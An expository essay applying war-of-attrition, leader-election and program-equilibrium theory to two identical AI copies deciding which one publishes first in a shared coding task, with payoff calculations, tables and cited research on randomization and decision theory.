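The war of attrition also has equilibria without any waiting. *War of attrition with implicit time cost* (Eriksson, Lindgren and Lundh, 2004) shows that these occur when one player gives way at once and the other is prepared to wait at least (F − L)/c, which is 10 periods in the coding example. If copy B will wait that long, copy A cannot gain by holding out, so A publishes immediately and gets 3 while B gets 4. The same equilibrium exists with the roles reversed.

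Hendricks and colleagues found a continuous range of equilibria between these extremes. One player moves at the start with some probability, and if it doesn't, both continue at the usual rates. Suppose A publishes at the start half the time. A still expects 3, B expects 3.5, and the average wait falls from 5 periods to 2.5. Only one player can have a chance of moving at the start, because if both did, each would prefer to wait a moment and see whether the other had moved.

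Every equilibrium in this range is at least as good for both copies as the symmetric one, and those without delay are the most efficient. The difficulty is agreeing on who gives way. Steg (2018), in *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, points out that a player can only try to win the follower's role by threatening to wait longer than the other, so the players compete over whose threat is more credible. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, describe the choice of roles as a further strategic problem that the players have to solve before the timing game starts.

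That problem has no solution inside the game when the players are identical, because any argument that copy A should give way applies equally to copy B. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) say in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* that asymmetric equilibria are impossible in a homogeneous population, because the players have no observable characteristic on which to base different behaviour.

An observable difference between the contestants can settle the contest even if it has nothing to do with strength or need. Maynard Smith labelled the two contestants A and B and considered the rule "stay if you are A, retreat if you are B". An animal that follows this rule earns half the prize's value, v/2, on average instead of zero, and once a population follows it, no alternative can spread. The opposite rule is just as stable, and whichever becomes established first will persist. In an experiment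 with hamadryas baboons, a male that had watched another male form a bond with a female did not challenge him. When the experimenter reversed the two males' roles with a second female, the male that had held back before kept her.

When payoffs differ, the equilibrium with random waiting can make the copy with more to lose by leading the more likely leader. Suppose copy A would get 3.5 from leading and copy B still 3, the case in which risk dominance made A the leader. In this equilibrium, each copy gives way at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between leading and waiting. B gains 1 by following, so A gives way at a rate of 0.1/1 = 0.1. A gains only 0.5 by following, so B gives way at a rate of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. B therefore leads two thirds of the time, although it has more to lose by leading. Results like this are a reason to doubt the equilibrium when players differ, and Hendricks and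 colleagues note that Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson argued in 1987 for the equilibria in which one player gives way at once.

Later work strengthens the doubt. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, let the players' payoffs during the contest fluctuate at random. If the players also get even slightly different amounts for giving way, neither randomises in any equilibrium where their choices depend only on current conditions. *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty* finds that in a similar model unequal players may still randomise, but only at isolated levels of the fluctuating payoff rather than gradually. Two copies with the same payoffs are an exception to both results, because they still have the equilibrium in which they randomise gradually and lose payoff by waiting.

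### What a deadline changes

Suppose the coding example has a deadline, after which copies still waiting must publish together. One can solve it backwards from the last period. In each period, the value of continuing, net of the 0.1 charge, replaces the default payoff d in the earlier formula, (3 − d)/(6 − d).

| Periods before forced simultaneous play | Chance of publishing in the first period | Games that end in simultaneous play | Expected payoff |
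|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 52% | 2.18 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 36% | 2.53 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 19% | 2.79 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 11% | 2.84 |
| No deadline | 0.08 | 4% | 2.84 |

The first row is the two-period game of the previous section with the charge for waiting added back. A deadline ten periods away barely changes how likely the copies are to publish at the start. As the deadline approaches, their probability of publishing rises from 0.08, reaching 0.41 in the last free period. A close deadline shortens the wait, but largely by causing clashes.

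Hendricks and colleagues show that in continuous time, the equilibria with random waiting disappear if reaching the deadline is worse than giving way just before it. Each player would want to give way at the last moment, but if one were going to do so, the other would wait for it. Only the equilibria in which one player gives way at the very start remain. The paper cites a model of oil exploration in which a firm loses its lease if it has not drilled by a certain date. Copies act in separate periods, so the table describes their situation better than this result does.

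A generous default, by contrast, can make both copies wait. Suppose a supervisor will step in at a known time and assign the roles at random, which is worth 3.5 to each copy minus the cost of waiting. If the supervisor arrives after four periods, waiting for the assignment is worth 3.1. Publishing immediately is worth only 3, so in continuous time neither copy publishes before the supervisor arrives.

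If the supervisor arrives after 20 periods, waiting for it is worth only 1.5. In the symmetric equilibrium, the copies give way at the usual rate for 15 periods. By then leading is also worth 1.5, so they stop giving way and wait for the supervisor. About 5% of games reach that point. Each copy's expected payoff is 3, the same as with no supervisor. In this example, the supervisor raises the copies' payoffs only if it arrives within five periods.

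This pattern requires the payoff from leading to fall to the value of the default at the same moment for both players. Hendricks and colleagues consider this unlikely unless the game is symmetric, but two copies with identical payoffs meet the condition automatically.

### When waiting is free

A session with nothing else to do may lose nothing by waiting. If c is zero, the formula gives a rate of zero, so neither player ever gives way. Eriksson and colleagues note that waiting forever is then a Nash equilibrium. In their contest, a tie gives each player the average of the two prizes, so a player who never gives way does at least as well as one who does.

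The coding example is less clear, because no work gets done if neither copy publishes. Suppose that outcome is worth zero. A copy that is certain the other will never publish should publish and get 3, so it is not an equilibrium for both to wait forever. But a copy that thinks the other might publish later should keep waiting, since it loses nothing by waiting. No symmetric equilibrium meets both conditions, so the theory makes no prediction for identical copies here. If each copy believes the other will eventually move, they deadlock.

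A deadline restores an equilibrium. Suppose the copies have ten periods in which each can publish or wait, followed by forced simultaneous play, and waiting does not lower their payoffs. Each copy then publishes in the first period with a probability of only 0.006, and this probability reaches 0.4 only in the last period before forced play. In 85% of games, no copy has published by halfway. Simultaneous play occurs in 20% of games, compared with 11% when waiting lowers payoffs by 0.1, but each copy's expected payoff is still 2.99 because the long wait does not reduce it.

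Waiting can also hurt players by keeping them out of other contests. In the model of Eriksson and colleagues, members of a large population meet in pairs again and again. The winner of a contest gets 1 and the loser gets k, however long the contest lasts. The population still has a steady state in which the staying times of the players available for a new contest follow an exponential distribution, as in Maynard Smith's model. On average, players spend a share (1 − k)/(1 + k) of their time locked in contests. This share is about 14% if the loser gets three quarters of the winner's prize, as in the coding example, and about 82% if the loser gets a tenth. The steady state is also unstable when k is that small, and simulated populations cycled between shorter and longer waits instead of settling down.

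### Private information as a cause of delay

So far each player has known everything about the other except its next move. Private information can shorten a contest. Nalebuff and Riley describe a war of attrition in which each player knows how much it values the prize but not how much its rival does. In the symmetric equilibrium, players don't need to randomise. Those who value the prize more wait longer, so the player who values it less gives way first.

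For example, suppose the players' values for the prize are spread evenly between 0 and 1, measured in units of waiting time. A player with a value of 0.5 gives way after 0.19 units, and one with a value of 0.9 after 1.40. The two players' combined waiting time is on average half of the winner's value, whereas it averages the full value when the values are known and equal. The waiting times look random to an outsider because they depend on each player's private value. Two copies with the same instructions and context would value the prize equally and give way at the same moment.

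Private information about the world can cause delay even when the players are not competing for anything. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) studies firms in a recession, some of which find a promising project. Finding one is a sign that the economy is recovering. A firm's profit does not depend on what the others do, but their investments reveal that they have found projects too, so each firm would like to see what the others do before it invests.

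In a two-firm example, the economy is good or bad with equal probability. Each firm finds a project with probability 0.8 in a good economy and 0.2 in a bad one. The project costs 0.7 and returns 1 if the economy is good and nothing if it is bad.

- A firm with a project believes that the economy is good with probability 0.8. It expects a profit of 0.1 from investing immediately.
- If it knew that the other firm had a project too, the probability would be 0.94 and the expected profit 0.24.
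- If it knew that the other firm had none, the probability would be 0.5, and it would expect to lose 0.2.

Suppose a profit is worth 5% less if it comes a period later. In the symmetric equilibrium, a firm with a project invests in the first period with probability 0.64. If one firm invests, the other sees it and follows. If neither invests, each takes the other's inaction as bad news, no longer expects to gain by investing, and never invests. When both firms have a project, the economy is very probably good, but 13% of the time neither firm ever invests.

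In this equilibrium each firm expects a profit of 0.1, the same as if it could not observe the other. Chamley and Gale prove that, in general, delay cancels out everything the firms could have gained by learning from each other. Waiting similarly cancels out the gain from going second in the war of attrition.

Increasing the loss from delay leaves the players' payoffs unchanged in a continuous war of attrition, but here it can prevent the collapse. If delaying a profit by one period cut its value by more than 39%, both firms would invest as soon as they found a project. Chamley and Gale accordingly find that a collapse is impossible when periods are long enough. When periods are very short, the game ends quickly but may end in a collapse. Adding firms does not speed up investment, because it only increases the number that delay. In very large groups, a spell of almost no investment leads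 to either a surge or a collapse.

This kind of delay happens only if the players know different things. If both copies have read the same files and drawn the same conclusions, neither can learn anything from the other's move. If they have read different files, the copy with stronger evidence has less to gain by waiting, so it may move first and end the wait. In Chamley and Gale's model, a firm invests at once if its expected profit is at least as high as the discounted value of learning everything the others know.

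### When going first pays more

*The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) models two firms deciding when to invest in a project. The first to invest gains a larger market share, while the second learns from the first firm's investment whether the project is good. The firms fight a war of attrition if the information is worth more than the extra market share, and race to invest first if it is worth less.

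Steg covers both situations in one model, in which L, F and S can change at random over time. While the expected payoff from leading later is at least as high as the payoff from leading now, waiting brings no expected loss and neither player needs to move. Once further delay brings an expected loss and F is above L, the players give way gradually, at a rate equal to that loss divided by F − L. This is the formula c/(F − L) with a c that varies. If L is above F, the players usually move abruptly, each trying to move first.

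Steg's example is a market with two firms that can each leave permanently. Suppose operating costs each firm 1 a year, a firm left alone would earn twice the revenue, interest is 5%, and revenue has no trend but fluctuates by about 20% a year. Each firm stays until its revenue falls to 0.54, because conditions may improve. Between 0.54 and 0.27, the firms are in a war of attrition. Each leaves at a rate of 0.11 a year when revenue is 0.5 and 0.33 when it is 0.4, because at lower revenue the losses are larger and having the market to itself is worth less. Below 0.27, even a firm on its own would leave, so both leave immediately. If revenue recovers above 0.54 during the contest, both firms stay again.

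Swapping L and F in the coding example gives the first mover the advantage, since the leader now gets 4 and the follower 3. With everything else unchanged, each copy publishes with probability 0.39 per period instead of 0.079. The average wait drops from 5.6 periods to 0.6, but the share of games that end in a clash rises from 4% to 24%. The expected payoff stays at 2.84, but the copies now lose by colliding, whereas they lost mainly by waiting when the second mover had the advantage.

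The equality holds because L and F enter the equation for V in the same way. As the periods become shorter, the payoff rises towards 3, the smaller of the two prizes, whichever role it belongs to. Steg proves a general limit for games in which simultaneous moves are the worst outcome. If the players expect equal payoffs at every stage, neither can expect more than it would get by choosing the best moment to collect the smaller of L and F. The limit would not apply if a coin toss assigned the roles, because the copies would expect different payoffs once they had seen the result. Each would expect 3.5 before the toss.

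## Why identical programs need a difference or a random draw to settle who goes first

In both kinds of timing game, the best outcomes give the two players different roles, but identical players have no way to decide who takes which. Computer scientists call the same problem leader election. Several connected processors run the same program, and exactly one must declare itself the leader while the others declare that they are not.

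### Why identical copies stay identical

In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that no deterministic program can elect a leader if the processors have no names and the network looks the same from each of them. The lecture notes *Leader Election* give a short proof for processors that work in rounds. All of them start in the same state. If they begin a round in the same state, they send and receive the same messages and do the same calculation, so they also end it in the same state. If one declares itself the leader, they all do so in the same round.

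For two copies, becoming the leader means publishing first. Two deterministic copies that run in step on identical inputs make the same choice in every period, so they either publish in the same period or both wait forever. In the coding example, the best they can do is both publish immediately, which gives each a payoff of 1.

Messages between the copies do not help, because each receives a message identical to the one it sent. If one writes "you go first", so does the other. Each copy can tell its own messages from the other's, but if both follow a rule such as "the other copy publishes", both wait.

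Partial symmetry is enough to cause the problem. Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* recounts Angluin's argument about a ring of four processors in which opposite processors are always in the same state. If one processor decides that it is the leader, the opposite one decides that it is the leader too, so the program either produces two leaders or never stops.

No deterministic program can settle who goes first when identical copies run exactly in step. Copies on real servers rarely do, and the slower one may see the faster one's move in time, but a program that works at any combination of speeds must also work when the copies run in step.

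The same property makes identical copies very good at matching each other's choices. Deterministic copies that choose between two equally good data formats always pick the same one, so they fail if they need to choose different formats.

If the copies have different labels, they can take different roles by following the same rule, such as "A publishes first". Two copies of a model are likely to think of the same rule. Their tasks can also serve as labels. In the coding example, "the storage part goes first" would work if each copy knows both tasks. With a rule like this, each copy gets 3.5 on average.

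### Separating by chance

Two copies with nothing to tell them apart can still act differently if each chooses at random. If each independently publishes with probability p, the chance that exactly one publishes is 2p(1 − p). This chance is highest when p is one half, and even then both publish or both wait half the time.

If failed attempts do little harm, the copies can try again. Itai and Rodeh's method for a ring of processors works in phases. When k processors are still in contention, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/k. A lone candidate becomes the leader. If there are several candidates, only they continue to the next phase, and if there are none, all k try again. Two processors need two phases on average, and the chance that they are still undecided after ten is about one in a thousand. In very large rings, the average is about 2.44 phases.

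No number of phases guarantees success. Itai and Rodeh say the choice is between a program that might never stop and one that might stop with the wrong result. Their method might never stop, but the probability of that is zero.

In *On the Advantages of Free Choice* (1981), Lehmann and Rabin found the same pattern in a problem closer to deadlock. Philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the two nearest chopsticks to eat. If they all pick up the left one and hold it, they wait forever. Lehmann and Rabin proved that no deterministic program prevents deadlock if all the philosophers run it from the same starting state without a central coordinator. If they take turns, one step each, they are all in the same position again at the end of every round.

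In Lehmann and Rabin's solution, a hungry philosopher chooses the left or right chopstick at random, waits until it is free and picks it up. If the other chopstick is not free, the philosopher puts the first one down and chooses again at random. The probability of deadlock is zero, even if an opponent who can see every past choice decides who acts next. Such an opponent can still keep one philosopher from ever eating, and preventing that takes a more elaborate program. For copies that share a long series of tasks, the equivalent risk is that work continues but the timing keeps putting the same copy in the worse role.

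These methods all need separate random draws. Chalopin and Godard (2026), in *Leveraging Structural Knowledge for Solving Election in Anonymous Networks with Shared Randomness*, study networks in which some processors share a source of random bits and so always get the same ones. Two copies that run the same random generator from the same seed also get the same bits, so they stay identical. One processor with its own source is enough to break the symmetry.

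If every pair of processors is directly connected, they can elect a leader without risk of a wrong result if the sizes of the groups that share a source of randomness have no common divisor above 1. Five copies split into a group of two and a group of three can do it, but four copies split into two pairs cannot.

Processors may also need to be given their total number. According to *Leader Election*, they cannot use random draws to determine whether their ring has three processors or six, because opposite processors in the larger ring might draw the same bits. Copies that can see a list of everyone on their channel avoid this problem.

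### Larger groups and the Platonia dilemma

Suppose N copies each independently move with probability p, and they succeed only if exactly one moves. Their chance of success is Np(1 − p)^(N − 1), which is highest at p = 1/N. That maximum is 50% for two copies, 44% for three and 38% for twenty, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows.

Hofstadter (1985) posed this problem as the Platonia dilemma. Each of twenty people can send a telegram, and a sender wins a large prize only if nobody else sends one. Hofstadter called players superrational if they assume that everyone facing the same problem will reason to the same answer. Such players see that nobody wins if they all send a telegram or if none of them does. Each should therefore roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one chosen side comes up. Each player then has just under a 2% chance of winning.

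Having everyone roll is not a Nash equilibrium. A player who expects the other nineteen to roll dice could send a telegram without rolling and win 38% of the time. A player who rolls the wrong number is also tempted to send one anyway, since staying out can't win. Hofstadter replied that someone who ignores a bad roll never decided to follow the die. For players who doubted their willpower, he imagined a button that rolls the die and acts on the result before they can reconsider.

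Hofstadter then tried a related game on readers of *Scientific American*. Anyone could enter a lottery as many times as they liked, but the prize was a million dollars divided by the total number of entries. Hofstadter guessed that about 10,000 people had read the rules carefully. If each had entered once with a probability of 1 in 6,667, the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000. Instead, more than 2,000 people entered. Of these, 1,133 entered once, and some claimed so many entries that the prize was effectively zero. A few readers wrote that they had rolled a die and stayed out. These players were not copies of one another, and many who named huge numbers thought nobody else would do the same.

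### Comparing random numbers before acting

The limit of one half applies when a copy's random draw directly determines whether it moves. If the copies share a channel, they can instead draw random numbers, post them, and let the copy with the higher number go first. If each number has k random bits, two copies draw different numbers with probability 1 − 2^(−k). This probability is one half for one bit and 99.9% for ten.

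Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, proved that when identical players must all choose different actions, their chance of success is at most the chance that their random strings all differ. They also built random draws into a neural network that several agents share. At every step, each agent draws a number that the others can see, then ignores the agents with lower numbers. The agent with the highest number therefore acts without considering the others, and they take it into account.

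Patil and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents on a two-player game that pays only if the players choose different actions. Six standard methods with shared networks never succeeded when each agent took its most probable action, and succeeded 50% of the time when the agents chose at random. Ranking the agents by random numbers raised the success rate to 100%. Replacing the ranking with dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random, left the success rate at 50%, so random noise alone did not help. A method that gave the agents a fixed order also reached 100%, as expected, because the order distinguishes them.

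The agents had to learn how to use their ranks, which was harder in larger groups. Three agents choosing among three actions also reached 100%, compared with 22% for most of the other methods. But agents trained in pairs failed every time when a third agent joined them, and training with five agents failed. In a food-gathering task, the ranking made little difference because the agents' different positions already distinguished them. These were small networks trained for each game, so the results are weak evidence about whether language models would arrive at the method on their own.

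If the copy with the higher number goes first and both prefer to follow, each has a reason to cheat by posting a zero instead of drawing at random. If both do this, they tie. A rule like the one in rock, paper, scissors removes this incentive. Suppose the numbers 1 to 101 form a circle, and a copy becomes the follower if its number is between 1 and 50 steps ahead of the other's. Against a copy that draws at random, every number gives the same chance of following. A copy could still cheat by reading the other's number before choosing its own, so both must post at the same time.

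Once the copies have posted different numbers, neither has a reason to abandon its role. The leader expects the other copy to wait, so delaying would reduce its payoff by 0.1 per period. If the exchange of numbers takes one period, the arrangement is worth about 3.4 to each copy.

### The best common policy in the coding example

Suppose the copies have no labels and cannot exchange numbers first. They can still choose one rule for both. Because they face the same situation again whenever both have waited, the best common policy uses the same probability p in every period. Each copy's expected payoff is

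V = [7p(1 − p) + p² − 0.1(1 − p)²] / [1 − (1 − p)²].

The numerator is a copy's average payoff in one period. Its first term is 3.5 times the chance that exactly one copy publishes, the second is the payoff from a clash, and the third is the loss when both wait. The denominator is the chance that the game ends in that period. V is highest when 5p² + 0.2p − 0.2 = 0, which gives p = 0.18 and V = 3.05.

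| Arrangement | Chance of publishing per period | Average wait in periods | Games that end in a clash | Payoff per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric equilibrium | 0.079 | 5.6 | 4% | 2.84 |
| Best common policy | 0.18 | 2.0 | 10% | 3.05 |
| Fair coin in every period | 0.50 | 0.3 | 33% | 2.63 |
| Numbers exchanged first | – | 1 | Almost none | 3.4 |
| Label that settles the order | – | 0 | None | 3.5 |

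A fair coin gives the best chance that exactly one copy moves in any one period, but it is a poor rule here. A clash is final and leaves each copy 2.5 worse off than an orderly result, while another period of waiting lowers each copy's payoff by only 0.1. The copies should therefore risk several periods of waiting to avoid a clash.

The best common policy depends on the average of L and F, not on the difference between them. If L fell to 1.5 and F rose to 5.5, the best common policy would still be to publish with a probability of 0.18, for an expected payoff of 3.05. In the equilibrium, however, each copy would publish with a probability of only 0.024, because leading would be worth so much less than following, and its expected payoff would fall to 1.49.

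Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018) formally define this kind of policy in *Superrational types*. A superrational mixed strategy gives each player the highest expected payoff possible when everyone uses the same strategy. The paper proves that every symmetric game has at least one such strategy. Its payoff can be higher or lower than that of a Nash equilibrium. Superrational players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and do better than selfish ones. In a game that gives each player 1 if they choose different actions, superrational players each toss a coin and get 0.5 on average, while either equilibrium with fixed roles gives them 1.

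### Whether a copy should keep to the common policy

Suppose copy A expects copy B to publish with probability 0.18 in every period. If A publishes now, it gets 2.64 on average. If it waits until B publishes, it gets 4 minus the loss from about 4.6 periods of waiting, or 3.54 on average. That is more than the 3.05 it would get from the common policy. Copy B can make the same calculation, and if both act on it, neither ever publishes.

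Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes, and it recommends waiting as long as A's expectation about B stays at 0.18. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* argues that a good decision should produce a good outcome, not merely evidence of one. Copy B runs in its own session and makes its own draws, and nothing A does before publishing can change them. A's decision to wait may be evidence that B will wait too, but it does not cause B to wait.

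*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) formalizes the idea for a player who faces the same choice more than once and can't tell the occasions apart. A causal reasoner considers changing its action on this occasion alone and assumes it follows its old policy on the others. The standard example is a driver who must take the second of two exits that look alike. If the driver's policy is to take every exit, causal reasoning recommends driving past this one and leaving at the next. But the driver can't tell the exits apart, so the same argument applies at the second exit. The two copies are in a similar position, with separate sessions instead of exits.

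Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the agent should expect after learning that it has taken it. If A decides to wait for B, it should expect that B has decided to wait for A, so waiting looks like a very bad choice. Hofstadter reached the same conclusion without a formal theory, arguing that people who know they are typical should act as though many others will do what they do. In functional decision theory, according to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an agent should ask which output of its decision function would have the best result, and treat every other system that computes the same function as giving the same output. Two copies of a program are the clearest example of such systems. All three arguments favour the common policy over waiting for the other copy.

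The dispute is old. Hofstadter reports that the logician Raymond Smullyan insisted on defecting in a single prisoner's dilemma even against a twin or a clone, and wavered only when the other player was a mirror image. But the causal argument for waiting is weaker than the one for defecting, because defecting gives a better result whatever the other player does, while waiting does so only if the other copy is likely enough to publish. A has good reason to think that B will reason as it does.

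A causal reasoner that takes this into account cannot settle on waiting. If B will wait forever, A should publish now and get 3. But B would then publish now as well, so A should wait. Two identical copies that stop reasoning after the same number of steps will always do the same thing, so they end in deadlock if both wait or a clash if both publish. The only self-consistent expectation is the equilibrium probability of 0.079, at which publishing and waiting are equally good.

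Some philosophers think causal deliberation should end at such a point. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) discusses a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace in which an agent keeps adjusting its inclinations until it reaches a "mixed" decision. Plommer argues that in many cases the proposal relies on an incorrect calculation of expected payoffs, and tentatively prefers a similar process suggested by James Joyce. If causal reasoners settle on the equilibrium, the copies avoid deadlock, but each copy's expected payoff is 0.21 lower than under the common policy.

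Copies also have to keep to the common policy after they see their draws. In the Platonia dilemma, players whose roll keeps them out are tempted to break it. In the coding example, a copy whose draw requires it to publish is tempted to wait. Publishing is then worth 2.64, but waiting one more period and then returning to the rule would be worth 3.14 if the other copy kept to the rule. Hofstadter's button would work here too. A copy could run a short script that draws a number and publishes immediately if the number is low enough.

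Much of the disagreement disappears if the copies do not care which of them leads. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves that when all players always get the same payoff, any common policy that small shared changes cannot improve is also a Nash equilibrium. In the coding example, if each copy values the average of their two payoffs and the other publishes with probability 0.18, publishing and waiting are both worth 3.05, so even a causal reasoner gains nothing by departing from the rule. This may well describe two copies working for one user, since both want the finished program to work. But a copy also loses nothing by waiting, so the copies still need a reason to keep publishing at the right rate.

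### Recognising a copy and drawing at the right rate

The argument for the common policy assumes that each copy knows that the other will reason as it does. Certainty isn't necessary. In the two-period version of the coding example, the best common policy is to publish early with probability 0.5, which is worth 2.25. Suppose an evidential reasoner thinks with probability r that the other player is a copy following the same rule. Otherwise it is an unrelated player who publishes early half the time. The best probability of publishing early is then

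p = 0.5 − 0.05(1 − r)/r.

If the probability r that the other player is a copy is one half, the copy publishes with probability p = 0.45. If r is 0.2, p is 0.3. The copy is certain to wait only if r is below 1 in 11, so a modest belief that the other player is a copy is enough to keep the policy mostly intact. That belief would affect a causal reasoner's choice only by changing how often it expected the other player to publish.

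The copies must also be able to publish at their chosen rate, which language models often can't do unaided. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to draw numbers from 15 probability distributions. When a model produced many numbers in one answer, the median pass rate was 7%. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. Separate requests more closely resemble two copies each making one draw in their own session.

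Models struggle more with drawing the numbers than with knowing the right odds. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which game-playing models worked out the correct mixed strategy but could not follow it. The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), the bias of four models' coin flips varied significantly with how the prompt described the probabilities. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models gave nearly even coin tosses when prompted in one language but collapsed to a single answer in another.

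A moderate error in the publishing probability does little harm in the coding example. Because the copies share weights, both will probably err in the same direction. If both publish with probability 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 0.18, each copy's expected result is still about 2.95. If both publish with probability 0.01, they wait 49 periods on average and the expected result falls to −1.4. At a probability of 0.9, about 82% of games end in a clash and the expected result is 1.45. A model that always gives the same answer is effectively deterministic, so Angluin's result applies to its copies.

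Prompting can reduce the bias. *Flipping Against All Odds* gives the model ordinary-language instructions for a version of rejection sampling, in which it proposes an outcome and then accepts or rejects it with a suitable probability. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* has the model write two strings of characters, which a formula combines into a roughly uniform number between 0 and 1. A copy that can run code can more simply use an ordinary random number generator and publish if the result is below 0.18, as long as the two copies' generators start from different seeds.

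## Waiting for a prediction instead of an action

Instead of watching the channel for the other's choice, a copy could try to predict it. If copy A can tell that copy B is about to publish, A should wait, and if A can tell that B will keep waiting, A should publish. But B may be trying to predict A in the same way. Each copy is then waiting for the result of the other's reasoning, and neither publishes in the meantime.

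### Earlier and later in logical time

Demski (2018) describes this informally in *Logical Time*. A chess player considers moving a bishop, imagines the game that would follow, sees that it ends in a loss, and leaves the bishop where it is. The imagined game never takes place, but the real move depends on it, so the real move is later in logical time. Similarly, when an agent acts on a prediction of another's choice, its action is logically later than that choice, even if it happens first by the clock.

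Two agents that try to predict each other are therefore competing to be later. Demski adds that trying to be later is not always wise. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. If one driver is certain to go straight and the other can predict this, the other will swerve, so being earlier can be an advantage.

The coding example includes both cases. If A can predict the interface that B will publish, A can adapt to it without waiting. A then gets 4 and B gets 3, even if they publish in the same period, so each copy does better as the one that predicts. Now suppose A can predict only whether B will publish or wait. Waiting corresponds to driving straight, and publishing to swerving. If B is certain to wait, A does best to publish, which gives B 4 and A 3, so each copy does better as the one that is predictable.

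### Why mutual simulation never ends

The most reliable way to predict what a program will do is to run it. Suppose each copy could read the other's source code and followed this rule: "Run the other copy's program. If it publishes, wait. If it waits, publish." Copy A starts by running copy B's program, which starts by running A's, which starts by running B's, and so on. No run can finish before the one it started, so none ever finishes, and the copies are deadlocked even though neither is watching the channel.

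The problem arises only when both programs simulate. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, points out that the idea works if one player submits a program first and the other then responds to it.

Unlimited computing power would not solve the problem for copies trying to take different roles. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes ContrarianBot, a program that tries to do the opposite of its opponent. It searches for a proof of its opponent's action, without running the opponent's code, and takes a fallback action if it finds none. No prediction it makes about its own copy can be correct, because the copy would make the same prediction and then do the opposite of what was predicted.

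In the coding example, the outcome depends on the fallback, which is what a copy does when it finds no proof. Suppose each copy waits if it can prove that the other will publish, and otherwise publishes. Two identical copies can't find such a proof, because both would then wait and the proof would be false. Both searches fail, so both copies publish. If each copy instead publishes when it can prove that the other will wait, and otherwise waits, both searches fail again and the copies deadlock.

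Copies that want to match have an easier task. A program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates will cooperate with its own copy. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. As Oesterheld explains to Filan, the program must look for a proof of the good outcome. Two copies that each defect if they can prove the other defects will both defect.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* warns that conditional commitments may also lead to circular reasoning or fail to determine a single outcome. If both copies promise "I'll publish if you wait", either one could publish without breaking a promise, so they still haven't settled which one will.

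### Comparing programs instead of running them

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) avoids simulation by having each player submit a program that can compare its own text with the other's. The idea comes from von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The programs contain no loops, so they always halt. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game of choosing programs.

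Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the two players' programs have identical text and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they both cooperate. If only one does, it defects, and the other player does no better than if both had defected.

The same method makes the common policy stable in the two-period version of the coding example. Suppose each copy's program is "if the other program is identical to this one, publish early with probability 0.5; otherwise, publish early with probability 0.4". Two copies that run this program get 2.25 each. If one copy switches to a different program, the other publishes early with probability 0.4, and the copy that switched can get at most 2.2. So even a causal reasoner has no reason to switch, provided the other copy can read whichever program it chooses.

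Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. These payoffs include 3 for one copy and 4 for the other. Tennenholtz's language gives each program its player's number, so the same program can tell player 1 to publish and player 2 to wait. The number is a label like those in the previous section, and without it identical programs could act differently only by chance.

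Text comparison is fragile. As Oesterheld tells Filan, two such programs defect against each other if one has an extra space, or if one is written "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" and the other "if they are equal, cooperate, else defect".

### Making computation costly

Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows programs that might run forever but multiplies a program's payoff by δ^t, where t is the number of steps it takes and δ is slightly below 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10^(−12), at which a billion steps reduce the payoff by 0.1% and a trillion reduce it by 63%. A program that never halts gets zero. If its opponent halts, the opponent gets the best payoff its action could have brought.

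Two programs that simulate each other forever then can't be an equilibrium when payoffs are positive, because either player would gain by submitting a program that stops and chooses any action. In the coding example, a program that immediately chose to wait while the other ran forever would get a payoff of almost 4.

Fortnow's equilibrium programs also determine which action each player takes. Each player draws a random string of bits and writes it into its program. Each program then checks whether the rest of the other program's text is as expected. If so, it combines the two strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Both programs look up the result in the same table, which assigns an action to each player.

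With one bit each, the table for the coding example could be "0: A publishes and B waits; 1: B publishes and A waits". If A drew 0 and B drew 1, the result is 1 and B publishes. As with the circle of numbers in the previous section, a copy cannot improve its chances by choosing its bit deliberately if the other's is random. Each copy therefore expects nearly 3.5. Tennenholtz's programs draw independently, so they can give either copy the better role but cannot use a shared coin toss to decide which copy gets it. Fortnow's table still needs labels, because it refers to A and B.

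If the other program does not have the expected text, Fortnow's program runs it, then chooses the action that hurts the other program most. In the two-period example, Fortnow's program would publish if the other published and wait if the other waited, leaving the other with 1. The other program might try to avoid this by simulating Fortnow's program in return, but then neither would halt and the player that deviated would get zero.

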